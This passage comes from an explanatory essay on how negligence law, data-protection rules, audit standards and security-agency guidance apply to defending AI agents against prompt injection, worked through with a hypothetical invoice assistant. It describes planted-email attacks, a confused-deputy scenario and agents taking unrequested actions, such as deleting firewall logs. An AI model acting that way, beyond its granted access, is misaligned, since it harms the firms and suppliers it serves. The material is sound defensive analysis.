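Most products available in 2026 seem to use coarser controls than CaMeL or FIDES. Claude Code combines a model's assessment of proposed actions with permission rules and an optional sandbox, which limits what a program can access on the computer. Willison reports that in 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, which relies on the model's assessment, the default for its Pro, Max and Team plans. Customers on these plans still have to turn on the sandbox themselves.

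Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* found the same choice in OpenClaw, another agent, which can run each session's tool calls in a separate container. Users have to switch this on, and it is "not a perfect security boundary", according to OpenClaw's documentation. Sophos also describes nono, a tool that has the operating system enforce a list of what an agent may access from the moment the agent starts. It suits agents on a developer's own machine better than those that run remotely for long periods. These controls can keep an agent away from files it doesn't need, but they don't track which supplier's data is in a reply.

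Microsoft has published FIDES as research code with a tutorial, but a firm that wants this kind of protection may have to build some of it. Separate runs that open only the sender's own records would prevent the invoice leak without a special interpreter, provided the software also limited replies to that supplier's address on file. If a supplier's new bookkeeper wrote from an unfamiliar address, the assistant would have no records to open, and the clerk would have to handle the message.

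## What "reasonable" means in law and in auditing

Every message the software passes to the clerk takes up time the firm hoped to save. The law usually requires the firm to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions a sensible organisation would take in its position. In auditing, reasonable assurance means high but not absolute confidence that a stated claim is free of material error. Managers sometimes call a risk reasonable when they have simply decided to bear it, but "acceptable residual risk" is a clearer term for that.

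A firm can meet one of these standards and fail another. An auditor may have excellent evidence that staff follow the payment policy, even though the policy is careless. Managers may accept a risk of leaked invoices that falls mostly on suppliers, who never agreed to it.

### A barge without an attendant

In January 1944, a row of barges broke loose from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had readjusted the mooring lines. One of them, the Anna C, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two tugs with pumps could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before and nobody was aboard to notice the leak. The Anna C sank with its cargo of flour.

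Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), he reviewed the earlier cases, found no general rule about absent attendants, and explained why there couldn't be one. The owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge will break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

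B < P × L

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He noted that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, but also that a barge's attendant must be able to go ashore sometimes. The harbour was busy with wartime traffic and the attendant had been away for 21 hours without a good excuse, so the court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. It left open whether this applied at night.

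The owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking but none of the loss from the collision, because an attendant couldn't have prevented the breakaway. A court could treat a firm that deploys an agent similarly. The firm might not be to blame when a stranger's email misleads the agent, but it may be to blame if nobody was checking what the agent sent out.

### The price of a phone call

Suppose one in 10,000 supplier messages is a forgery that gives new bank details, and each forgery costs the firm £50,000. The expected loss is £5 a message. The firm could phone the supplier, on a number already on file, whenever a message gives new bank details. If one message in 100 gives new details and each call costs £10, the precaution costs £0.10 a message.

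| | Cost per 10,000 messages | Cost per message |
|---|---|---|
| One successful forgery, if the firm never calls | £50,000 | £5.00 |
| Calls about the 100 changes of bank details | £1,000 | £0.10 |
| Calls about every message | £100,000 | £10.00 |

By Hand's formula, the firm should call about changes of bank details. The calls would pay for themselves even if they caught only one forgery in 50, or if forgeries were as rare as one in 500,000 messages. Calling about every message would cost twice as much as the forgeries do, and the extra calls would catch no more forgeries.

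When a firm already has some protection, it should compare the cost of a new precaution with the further loss it would prevent. Suppose the calls catch 95 per cent of forgeries, which reduces the expected loss to £0.25 a message. A detector that costs £0.40 a message is then too expensive, even if it catches every remaining forgery. Without the calls, the detector would be worth buying if it stopped more than 8 per cent of forgeries.

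The firm also has to count losses to other people, because negligence law is concerned with harm to them. A leak that only requires the firm to apologize may cause a supplier to lose a contract, so a firm that counts only its own losses will take too few precautions. Whether the supplier could recover its money is a separate question, because courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss and the parties' contract may already specify who pays.

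### Thieves who adjust

The firm doesn't know P. Even if its last 10,000 messages were all genuine, the true rate of forgery could still be as high as about three in 10,000, using the conventional 95 per cent bound. The expected loss could then be anything from almost nothing to £15 a message. The calls are cheap enough to be worth making over nearly all of that range, but the firm couldn't tell whether a control costing £3 a message was worth buying.

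Past experience is also a poor guide because an attacker, unlike a storm, looks for the weakest defence. According to Mondaq's *The Attacker Is The AI Now*, one attacker sent more than a million personalised emails to accounts-payable staff between 3 and 5 August 2026. Each claimed that the recipient's company owed just under $50,000 to ServiceNow, a software business. To make the claim convincing, the attacker put it in a fake thread between one of the company's executives and someone presented as ServiceNow's president. A firm that had estimated P from its July email could have been badly wrong by early August.

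Thieves also adapt to precautions. If the firm calls only when a supplier changes its bank details, a thief can pose as a supplier the firm has never paid. The firm would do better to verify every new account, however the request describes it, and to find the supplier's phone number independently if it has none on file. That costs more than £0.10 a message, but it leaves thieves fewer ways around the rule.

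The formula is therefore most useful when a cheap precaution prevents a severe loss, because even a bad estimate of P gives the same answer as a good one. When a costly defence has an uncertain effect, the firm can get almost any answer by choosing its estimates.

### When nobody else takes the precaution

The firm might argue that its competitors don't check new accounts either. Hand considered a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), which Whitney excerpts. Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. Radio forecasts had predicted worsening weather, and other tows had taken shelter. These tugs missed the forecasts because the crews' private radios were broken and the owner hadn't supplied any.

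In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the court held tugs without working radios liable even though only one coastal towing line equipped its tugs with them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must in the end decide what precautions to require.

That principle is broader than the court needed to decide the case. Some tugs had radios and others didn't, so there was no settled custom to overrule, and a good receiver was cheap and reasonably reliable. The decision is therefore most persuasive against a firm that omits a cheap, proven device that others already use. A payment system that accepts only verified accounts fits that description fairly well. CaMeL and FIDES don't yet, because few products use them and they make agents less useful.

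### The FTC and the trouble with vague orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, and uses it against companies that protect consumers' data poorly. In a statement on its fiftieth data-security settlement, the FTC (2014) said that security measures must be reasonable given the sensitivity and volume of the data, the size and complexity of the business, and the cost of available tools. The FTC doesn't require perfect security or treat a breach as proof that a company broke the law. According to the law firm Dechert (2026), it considers whether a company lacked precautions such as encryption, separated networks, monitoring for intrusions and training against phishing.

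A company's prior knowledge of a weakness can count against it. Inside Privacy reports that in a case against the education technology provider Illuminate, the FTC alleged that hackers used the login of an employee who had left more than three years earlier. The breach exposed the data of 10.1 million students. National Law Review's *When “We Take Security Seriously” Isn’t Enough* adds that a vendor had warned Illuminate of numerous weaknesses almost two years before the breach, according to the FTC. By the same reasoning, a firm whose own tester has shown that a planted email can extract invoices will struggle to call a later leak unforeseeable.

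In *LabMD v Fed Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit set aside an order that applied the FTC's flexible standard, because the order was too vague to enforce. An employee of LabMD, a medical laboratory, had installed a file-sharing program against company policy, which exposed a file of consumers' personal information. The order required LabMD to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information. The judges traced the FTC's standard to the law of negligence and assumed, without deciding, that LabMD had fallen short of it.

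The judges explained the problem with an imaginary hearing. The FTC complains that LabMD hasn't adopted some measure, *x*. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need *x*, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC disagrees. The judge can't tell from the order who is right. If the judge requires *x* anyway, the FTC can return later to ask for *y* and then *z*, until the court is running LabMD's business. Each violation, or each day of a continuing one, could cost LabMD up to $41,484, so the judges thought LabMD had to be able to tell what the order prohibited.

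The Eleventh Circuit also gave an example of an FTC order that might have been easy to enforce, one telling LabMD to eliminate the possibility of employees installing unauthorised programs. Hartzog (2018), writing with Daniel Solove, considered the decision quite narrow and "far from crippling" for the FTC. That seems right, since the judges rejected the wording of one order and not the duty behind it. But two auditors could disagree about whether an agent has reasonable protection against prompt injection, just as the two experts the judges described disagreed.

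### Article 32

In the European Union, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to secure personal data. The UK has kept essentially the same rule. It would apply to the names and emails of suppliers' staff, and to the bank details of suppliers who trade as individuals. The organisation must choose a level of security appropriate to the risk, taking account of:

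- the state of the art;
- the costs of implementation;
- the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing;
- the likelihood and severity of the risk to people's rights and freedoms.

Cost, likelihood and severity also appear in Hand's formula, but Article 32 doesn't reduce them to an inequality, and the relevant risk is to the people whose data the firm holds. The regulation doesn't define "state of the art". On a sensible reading, the phrase prevents a firm from relying on old methods when better ones are available at a bearable cost, much as the tug owners couldn't excuse their lack of radios. Article 32 also lists regular testing among the measures that may be appropriate, so a firm that tested its assistant only once, before launch, would have trouble defending itself after changing the model several times.

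In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency. It held that a breach doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove its measures were appropriate. The invoice firm would therefore need records of what it considered and why it chose its controls.

### Has anyone applied these duties to prompt injection?

No court or regulator seems to have decided yet whether a deployer's defences against prompt injection were reasonable. The most direct official statement is *Five steps to protect your organisation from AI-powered cyber threats* (2026), a May blog post from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It names indirect prompt injection among the main threats, reminds organisations of their duty to take appropriate measures, and recommends giving users, systems and applications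 access only to what they need. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* confirms that the duty to keep personal information secure covers whatever an agent processes. The German law firm Heuking (2026) advises companies to treat prompt injection as a concrete security problem. These sources don't specify which defences are enough, but they make it harder for a deployer to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

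The closest comparable penalty came in September 2026, when Massachusetts's securities regulator fined the online broker TradeZero America $750,000. *Broker TradeZero Fined Over Data Breach Tied To Chatbot* (Manganis, 2026) reports that an unvetted chatbot and lax security policies let hackers access the personal and financial information of nearly 15,000 customers. It isn't clear that prompt injection played any part.

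California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the company's role in the Hugging Face break-in, which had no outside attacker. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the attorney general calls the incident "entirely foreseeable" and relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (NPR, 2026) reports that the state also alleges a public nuisance, and that OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Hand would probably not have accepted that reply as a complete defence, but California is relying on different legal grounds, and no court has tested its allegations.

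Companies that make agents may also share liability when one goes wrong. At a banking event in November 2026, a senior New York enforcement attorney said that terms of service might not fully protect a company whose agent mishandles users' money. *NY Enforcer Flags Product Liability Risk For AI Agent Makers* (Hill, 2026) reports that the attorney cited product liability as a possible basis for consumer lawsuits. The FTC has recently focused on false statements about what AI products can do, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A supplier that advertises its assistant as immune to prompt injection may therefore be taking a bigger legal risk than one that admits it isn't.

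### What an auditor concludes

Under ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work on subjects other than past financial statements, reasonable assurance means that the auditor has gathered enough evidence to reduce the risk of endorsing a materially false claim to an acceptably low level. That risk is almost never zero, because auditors test samples and people can conceal things. Under the same standard, an auditor can instead give limited assurance, which takes less evidence and usually leads to a statement that the auditor found nothing to suggest the claim was wrong.

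The standard also requires suitable criteria, meaning benchmarks clear enough for different auditors to reach reasonably consistent conclusions about the same facts. "Reasonable protection against prompt injection" would fail that requirement because it is too vague, which is much the same reason the FTC's order failed in court.

The most familiar report for technology suppliers is SOC 2, which follows criteria from the American accountancy body AICPA. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and a supplier can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses whether controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The table applies the main audit terms to the firm's call-back rule.

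| Term | Meaning | At the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| Control objective | The outcome that the firm wants its controls to secure | Money goes only to accounts that a second person has verified |
| Design effectiveness | Whether the control would achieve the objective if it worked as described | It wouldn't if the assistant could edit the phone numbers on file |
| Operating effectiveness | Whether the control worked throughout the period | It didn't if an update switched off the payment hold for four days |
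| Exception | A case in which the control didn't work as described | The software released a payment to a new account without a record of the call |

The term "control objective" is used more in audits of financial controls. In SOC 2, the auditor uses the published criteria together with the supplier's own commitments to its customers. The criteria are broad, so those commitments must be specific for the report to be useful.

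An exception is material if it could change what a reader of the report decides. If one call is missing from the log but phone records prove it took place, the auditor will probably mention the gap and still conclude that the control worked. If the payment hold was off for four days and the firm paid eleven new accounts during that time, the exception is probably material even if all eleven were genuine, because only luck prevented a loss. The auditor would then normally qualify the opinion, which means stating that the objective wasn't met in that respect.

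### A sound audit and a breach

Suppose the auditor tests the payment hold from January to June, finds no exceptions and issues a clean report. In July, a stranger emails the assistant and gets it to send him a supplier's invoices. The audit may still have been sound, because its conclusion covered only payments during those six months. But the firm may have failed in its duty to the supplier, because it could have limited each reply to the sender's own records at little cost.

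Suppose a thief has taken over a supplier's phone line as well as its mailbox. The second person rings the number on file, the thief confirms the new account, and the firm loses £50,000. The control worked as designed, and a court might well find that the firm took reasonable care.

A breach sometimes reveals a bad audit. If the assistant could edit the phone numbers all along and the auditor never checked who had that permission, the auditor missed a design flaw. After a breach, reviewers can judge the audit by asking whether the evidence available at the time supported the auditor's conclusion.

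A supplier's clean SOC 2 report also gives little information about how a customer has set up the product. These reports often list controls that the customer must operate itself. The supplier may run a secure service while the invoice firm gives its assistant far more access than it needs.

### Wording the objective

If a firm adopts the objective "no injection ever succeeds", its auditor cannot confirm that the firm meets it, because no finite set of tests covers every possible email. A single successful injection would show that the firm has failed to meet it. The auditor would also have to decide whether a false invoice counts as an injection, and published definitions disagree on this.

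The objective "No injected message can release a payment" is much better, because ordinary software controls the release of payments. The auditor can trace every route by which money leaves the firm and check whether the assistant can use any of them. But the wording is still too narrow, because the firm could meet the objective and still lose money if the clerk who releases the queue overlooked a thief's account number.

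A stronger version would be: "Software releases no payment to an account until a second person has verified the account by phone, whatever the assistant has read or written." It doesn't mention injection, so it also covers forgery and honest mistakes. For the leak, the firm could add an objective that a supplier's invoices go only to that supplier's address on file. Payment amounts need their own rule, such as requiring a matching purchase order or a manager's approval.

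The drawback of specific objectives is that a firm can choose only those it is sure to meet. A customer who reads the clean report on payments might not notice that it leaves out misleading replies. The firm should therefore list the harms it considered and state which ones no objective covers. Someone with enough authority then has to accept each of those risks or pay to reduce it.

The ICO notes that organisations without full control over an agent's behaviour still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. That choice doesn't release them from their duties to other people. They also shouldn't judge a risk only by its average cost. If the firm receives 20,000 messages a year, at the forgery rate used earlier, and its calls catch 95 per cent of forgeries, it will lose an average of £5,000 a year, in the form of a £50,000 loss about once a decade. A large company would hardly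 notice that loss, but it could close a small one. Whoever accepts the risk should also reconsider it when the firm adds a tool or the supplier changes the model, because the earlier estimate was for a different system.

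## What security agencies and regulators ask of deployers

Whoever accepts a risk on a firm's behalf can compare the firm's controls with a good deal of published advice, most of it written by security agencies and standards bodies since 2025. Almost none of it is binding, but a court or an auditor may still treat it as evidence of what a careful firm would have done. The European Union's AI Act has legal force, but its strictest duties cover only certain uses of AI and don't start until December 2027.

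### Advice from six agencies

In May 2026, six cyber-security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint advice on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They wrote it for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, with separate recommendations for those who develop, sell and operate agents. The advice is not binding, and the agencies disclaim liability for any loss from relying on it.

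The agencies sort the risks into five groups and illustrate each with a scenario. The table pairs each scenario with a comparable weakness at the invoice firm.

| Risk group | The agencies' scenario | At the invoice firm |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | A procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts | The assistant's account can read every supplier's records |
| Design and configuration | A support agent relies on permission decisions made at start-up | Software checks permitted recipients once each morning, not for every reply |
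| Behaviour | An agent told to install a security patch also deletes firewall logs because a user asked it to | The assistant queues a payment early because an email calls it urgent |
| Structure | One agent passes false or hostile output to others, which accept it | A separate payment agent trusts the email agent's summary |
| Accountability | Several agents handle a payment and nobody can tell which made the error | The log shows a payment but not the email that led to it |

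The procurement scenario most resembles the invoice assistant. An organisation lets an agent manage purchase approvals and messages to vendors. To save time, it gives the agent wide access and reviews the permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's privileges, and changes contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts because it appears in the logs as a trusted agent's usual work.

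The agencies call this a confused deputy. In their scenario, the attacker gets in through a tool, but an instruction planted in an invoice could exploit the same permissions. If a log lists only the assistant's actions, an investigator can see that the assistant sent an invoice but not which email it had just read, and so can't tell a leak from a routine reply. The agencies recommend recording which tools an agent used and what information it retrieved.

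They treat prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models. In one of their examples, an agent that monitors a mailbox downloads malware because of a phishing email. They recommend ranking instructions by source, cleaning all inputs and using injection filters, but say that strong input controls only "partially mitigate" common risks. Most of their advice therefore concerns what an agent can do.

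An agent should have only the access its task requires, and software should check the agent's permission at each request. High-impact actions should require new credentials each time, and no agent should be able to change its own privileges. The assistant's ledger account does not follow this advice, because it can read every supplier's records all day.

The agencies also want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval, based on how much harm an action could do, how likely that harm is and whether anyone could undo it. Their examples of actions that need approval include sending data out of the network. Taken literally, that covers every reply to a supplier, so the clerk would have to read them all. The firm could reasonably argue that a reply can't do much damage if it contains only the sender's own invoices and goes to the address on file,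 and require approval for everything else.

The agencies recommend that operators log an agent's tool calls, decisions and use of memory, and that the agent have no write access to the logs. They admit that these logs are bulky, repetitive and hard to interpret. They also recommend keeping earlier versions of an agent so that the operator can return it to a known good state. Restoring an earlier version doesn't recall an email the agent has already sent, but the firm can cancel a queued payment at any time before the clerk releases it in the afternoon.

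### Are agents only for low-risk tasks?

The agencies' strictest advice is one sentence in their introduction. Organisations, they write, "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks".

The invoice assistant breaks this rule, since it handles bank details and prepares payments. Most agents that read a company's email would break it too, because even ordinary mailboxes contain personal data. One objection is that the rule is unrealistic. The agencies themselves write that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and they don't define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive". Some of their other advice would be pointless if everyone followed the rule. For example, they recommend agreement between several agents, as well as human approval, for high-stakes actions.

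Their conclusion is softer. It tells organisations to deploy agents in stages, starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks, and elsewhere they recommend widening an agent's access as evaluations support it. This suggests that the limit is a starting point, a reading that fits the rest of the document better. But the sentence in the introduction doesn't include that qualification, so an auditor who quotes it and a manager who quotes the conclusion could reach opposite verdicts on the same assistant.

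The case for the strict version rests on the difficulty of measuring an agent's security. The agencies warn that many existing evaluations give different results when the wording changes slightly and only partly capture real conditions, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". A firm that can't estimate how often its agent will fail can still limit the damage by restricting the agent to low-risk tasks. The agencies also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping processes that have little value, so a firm may need an agent for fewer tasks than it expected.

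That argument seems right for an agent whose only protection is its model. It is weaker where ordinary software rules out the serious harm. An assistant that can queue payments only to verified accounts does a less risky job than one that can enter any account number, though a manager might describe both tasks as "preparing payments". So the firm should judge the risk of a task with its controls in place. The other half of the sentence still counts against the assistant, though, because bank details are sensitive however well the software protects them.

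### The NCSC's four steps

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies, had published David C's blog post on prompt injection for security professionals five months earlier. The post has no legal force either, but it covers this one attack in more depth. Besides explaining why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over, he gives practical advice under four headings: awareness, secure design, making attacks harder and monitoring.

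Developers need to know that prompt injection exists, which not every course on building AI systems teaches. Security teams and risk owners also need to understand that no product will remove the risk. David C tells buyers to beware of anyone who claims to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who understand how their product reduces the risk.

For the design, he suggests estimating the damage by assuming that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools and asking what the worst outcome would be. A stranger with the invoice assistant's tools could search the whole ledger, write to anyone in the firm's name and queue a payment to any account. This estimate doesn't depend on how often the model is fooled. It takes a few minutes, and the firm can repeat it after each restriction.

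Making attacks harder covers methods such as marking outside text, though David C puts more weight on safeguards outside the model.

For monitoring, he recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. He expects most attackers to need several attempts, so failed tool calls may give early warning. This helps less against someone who has practised on a copy of the assistant. But even a single failure can be informative. If the mail server refuses to send one supplier's invoice to another supplier, the clerk should look at the email that led to the attempt, because an honest query would rarely cause it. The drawback of full logs is that they create another store of suppliers' data that the firm has to protect.

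### A European standard

David C linked his steps to TS 104 223, a specification published in April 2025 by the European standards body ETSI. ETSI says it has 13 principles, which expand into 72 more detailed ones that an organisation can track. Its successor, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), is a European standard, numbered EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption doesn't oblige firms to comply, but a customer can require compliance in a contract. Wired-Gov reports that the UK will update its code of practice on AI security to match.

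ETSI calls a deployer a "system operator". A firm that connects a bought model to its own ledger is probably a "developer" as well, because ETSI uses that word for anyone who creates or adapts an AI system. Requirements contain the word "shall" and recommendations the word "should", so an auditor can separate them easily. Among other things, a system operator shall:

- grant the AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs, and assess their risk;
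- test the system before deployment, with the developer's support;
- log the actions of the system and its users;
- tell users about security threats that the developer can't resolve.

Operators are required to keep logs ("shall") but only advised to analyse them ("should"), so a firm could meet the logging requirement with records that nobody ever opens. Using independent security testers is also only a recommendation.

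ETSI's standard mentions indirect prompt injection in its introduction, as an example of how AI differs from other software, but not in its requirements. The threat-modelling provision lists data poisoning and two attacks that extract information about a model's training data. Another provision, however, requires systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks", and ETSI defines an adversarial attack as specially crafted input that makes a model produce errors or unintended outcomes. That definition covers prompt injection. No auditor could confirm that an assistant withstands every such attack, and ETSI concedes that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems after an operator has applied controls. An auditor would therefore have to read "withstand" as "withstand to a stated degree", and the firm would have to specify that degree.

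### OWASP and Singapore

OWASP, a software-security non-profit, publishes lists of the most serious weaknesses for developers and security teams to use voluntarily. In its 2025 list for language-model applications, OWASP ranks prompt injection first and says it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists. Another entry, "excessive agency", covers systems with more functions, permissions or independence than they need. OWASP's 2026 list for agentic applications starts with "agent goal hijack", in which an attacker redirects an agent's goals through prompt injection or other means.

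These lists are useful starting points for a risk review but poor audit criteria, because they name weaknesses and suggest defences without specifying how much defence is enough.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026, for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build or buy them. The authority asks deployers to limit the risks in advance, keep named people accountable, apply technical controls and help users act responsibly. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a system because it has usually been right. This warning matters because the six agencies rely heavily on human approval. A clerk who has released 200 correct payment batches may hardly look at the next one. The firm could show the clerk only the unusual payments and explain why each is unusual, instead of asking for a signature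 on the whole list.

### Unfinished work at NIST

In the United States, the most relevant standards aren't ready. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that federal agencies use and many companies borrow from. In 2025 it proposed a set of overlays, each adapting controls from the catalogue to one kind of AI system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists overlays for single agents and for groups of agents, but both are still proposals. NIST has so far released an annotated outline of just one overlay, for predictive AI. A firm therefore can't yet ask an auditor to check its assistant against a NIST overlay for agents.

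NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS in October 2026 because an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new wording doesn't limit the overlays to superhuman machines.

In January 2026, NIST's centre for AI standards, CAISI, also asked the public how to secure and test agents, and named hijacking among the risks (CAISI, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury thinks the centre's agent standards initiative may eventually influence procurement rules, checks on vendors and what regulators expect. This is only a forecast, but it is plausible because many organisations already follow NIST's AI risk framework.

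*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), a NIST blog post from October, is more useful to a deployer today. It sets out ten tenets for giving agents identities and permissions, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under the tenets, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with access that is minimal, temporary and revocable. What the agent is permitted to do should be separate from what it decides to try. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient" and that stopping a confused deputy takes several measures together, including least privilege and deterministic access decisions, which ordinary software makes by fixed rules. NIST also acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully satisfy every tenet, so an auditor shouldn't treat all ten as a minimum.

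In November, NIST released a draft catalogue of attacks and defences, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), for comment until 18 December. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on attacks on agents and is intended for readers including those who deploy and govern agents. It is meant to establish a common vocabulary for later standards.

### When an injection counts as an incident

A shared vocabulary would help, because US agencies define incidents in a way that could confuse deployers. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, and says they may also apply to deployers. The practices cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. A footnote counts actions resulting from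 a prompt injection as instructed, since an attacker gave the instruction, so an injection is not the primary cause of a control incident.

By this definition, the invoice leak isn't a control incident, but it would still be a cybersecurity incident under the older definition the agencies quote, because it compromises the confidentiality of information without lawful authority. Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's approach leaves victims dangerously exposed. He is an executive at a security vendor, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

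The distinction makes sense in a document about agents that go wrong without an attacker. It is less helpful just after a leak, when the firm knows the assistant sent the wrong invoices but not why. A planted instruction, a false claim and an unprompted mistake can all leave the same entry in the mail log, so the firm should use one reporting procedure for all of them and determine the cause later.

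Finding the cause of an incident may be difficult. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports warnings from participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop, which more than 400 people attended. They said that ordinary network and login monitoring may miss a prompt injection entirely, and that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because the same system can respond differently the next time. Disconnecting one computer may not stop a compromised agent, because the agent can still use its credentials to reach other services. The invoice firm would need to revoke the assistant's access to the mailbox, ledger and bank queue, and should know in advance who can do that. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its general incident-response guide and write guidance on incidents involving autonomous agents.

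### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is law, and two of its articles bear directly on the security of agents. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised people to exploit weaknesses and change the systems' use, outputs or performance. The Act doesn't name prompt injection, but its examples of attacks include inputs designed to make a model produce errors. The Act requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks "where appropriate", so it doesn't require immunity. The duty falls on the provider, which is usually the company that developed the system or sells it under its own name.

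Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, and give oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

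Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, and many office agents aren't high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose is on a list that includes hiring, education, policing and decisions about individuals' credit.

| What the agent does | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Summarises email and schedules meetings | Normally no |
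| Answers suppliers and prepares payments | Normally no |
| Scores job applications | Yes |
| Decides whether a person is creditworthy | Yes |

The Act also exempts some systems whose purpose is on the list, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts systems that profile people.

Whether the Act classes a system as high-risk depends on what the system is for, and hardly at all on how much damage it could do if hijacked. An agent that only ranks CVs is high-risk, while one that can send the firm's money abroad may not be, because the Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights more than companies' finances. So a manager shouldn't assume that an agent is low-risk in the six agencies' sense because it isn't high-risk under the Act.

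A system's status can also change with its use. If the clerk starts asking the assistant which self-employed suppliers are creditworthy enough to be paid in advance, that use may well be on the high-risk list. A firm that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider under the Act, and takes on the obligations in Article 15 as well as those in Article 26.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Until then, an EU deployer's main duty to secure suppliers' personal data comes from the GDPR. That will remain the case for agents outside the high-risk rules.

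### Filters, risk limits and missing numbers

The main controls are the same in all this advice: agents should have little access, people should approve serious actions, and operators should test their agents and keep logs. The advice differs more on filters and on who decides how much risk is too much.

The six agencies recommend prompt injection filters, while David C warns against relying on lists of blocked phrases. They are unlikely to disagree in substance, since his own centre co-wrote the joint advice. The agencies pair filters with "semantic analysis", which looks at meaning as well as wording, and he accepts that detection can lower the risk. The danger is that a firm could install a phrase filter, treat the agencies' recommendation as met and change nothing else.

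The sources disagree more fundamentally about acceptable risk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners set the limit by the type of task. David C sets it by the risk that remains after the controls, and would reject a use if the system can't tolerate that risk. ETSI tells operators to choose controls with regard to cost and their "corporate risk tolerance". The invoice assistant fails the agencies' test as it stands, could pass David C's after a redesign, and might pass ETSI's if the directors accept the risk. ETSI's wording is the easiest to apply, but it is also the easiest to abuse because the directors may be accepting a loss that falls on suppliers.

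None of these documents sets a tolerable attack success rate or specifies how many attempts a tester should make, how skilled the tester should be or how much the tester should know about the defences. Agencies have good reason not to set one rate for every agent, since the same rate represents different risks depending on the attacker and the harm. But they could at least specify how to test for a given kind of harm, so that two firms' results were roughly comparable.

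Before a test begins, a firm should write down what the attacker is assumed to know, how many attempts the attacker gets and the highest acceptable rate for each harm. Otherwise, it can follow the advice on testing by running a hundred well-known attacks and reporting that none worked. It can also run a harder test, see 3 per cent of attacks succeed and only then decide that 3 per cent is acceptable.

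## How an auditor can examine an agent

An auditor has to work out which harms an attacker could cause before anyone can set an acceptable failure rate for each, so an audit of the invoice assistant should start with what the assistant can reach. Suppose the firm has redesigned the assistant since the leak and hires an auditor to find out whether the new controls work. Software now starts a fresh run for each supplier, opens only that supplier's records and sends replies only to the address on file. It also holds every payment to a new account until a second person has phoned the supplier.

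### What the assistant can reach

*AgentLens* (2026), a method for auditing agents before launch, assumes that the auditor has the agent's source code, configuration, prompts, tool definitions and permission settings. It also assumes that the auditor can run the agent in a test environment that keeps its normal workflow and defences, and can observe its tool calls, logs and changes to data. The method is meant for an in-house engineer, but an outside auditor needs much the same access. Logs show only what the agent has already done, so the auditor also needs the permission settings to see what else it could do.

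The auditor asks the firm for a list of the assistant's inputs, data, tools and credentials, then compares the list with the settings.

| | On the firm's list | What the auditor adds |
|---|---|---|
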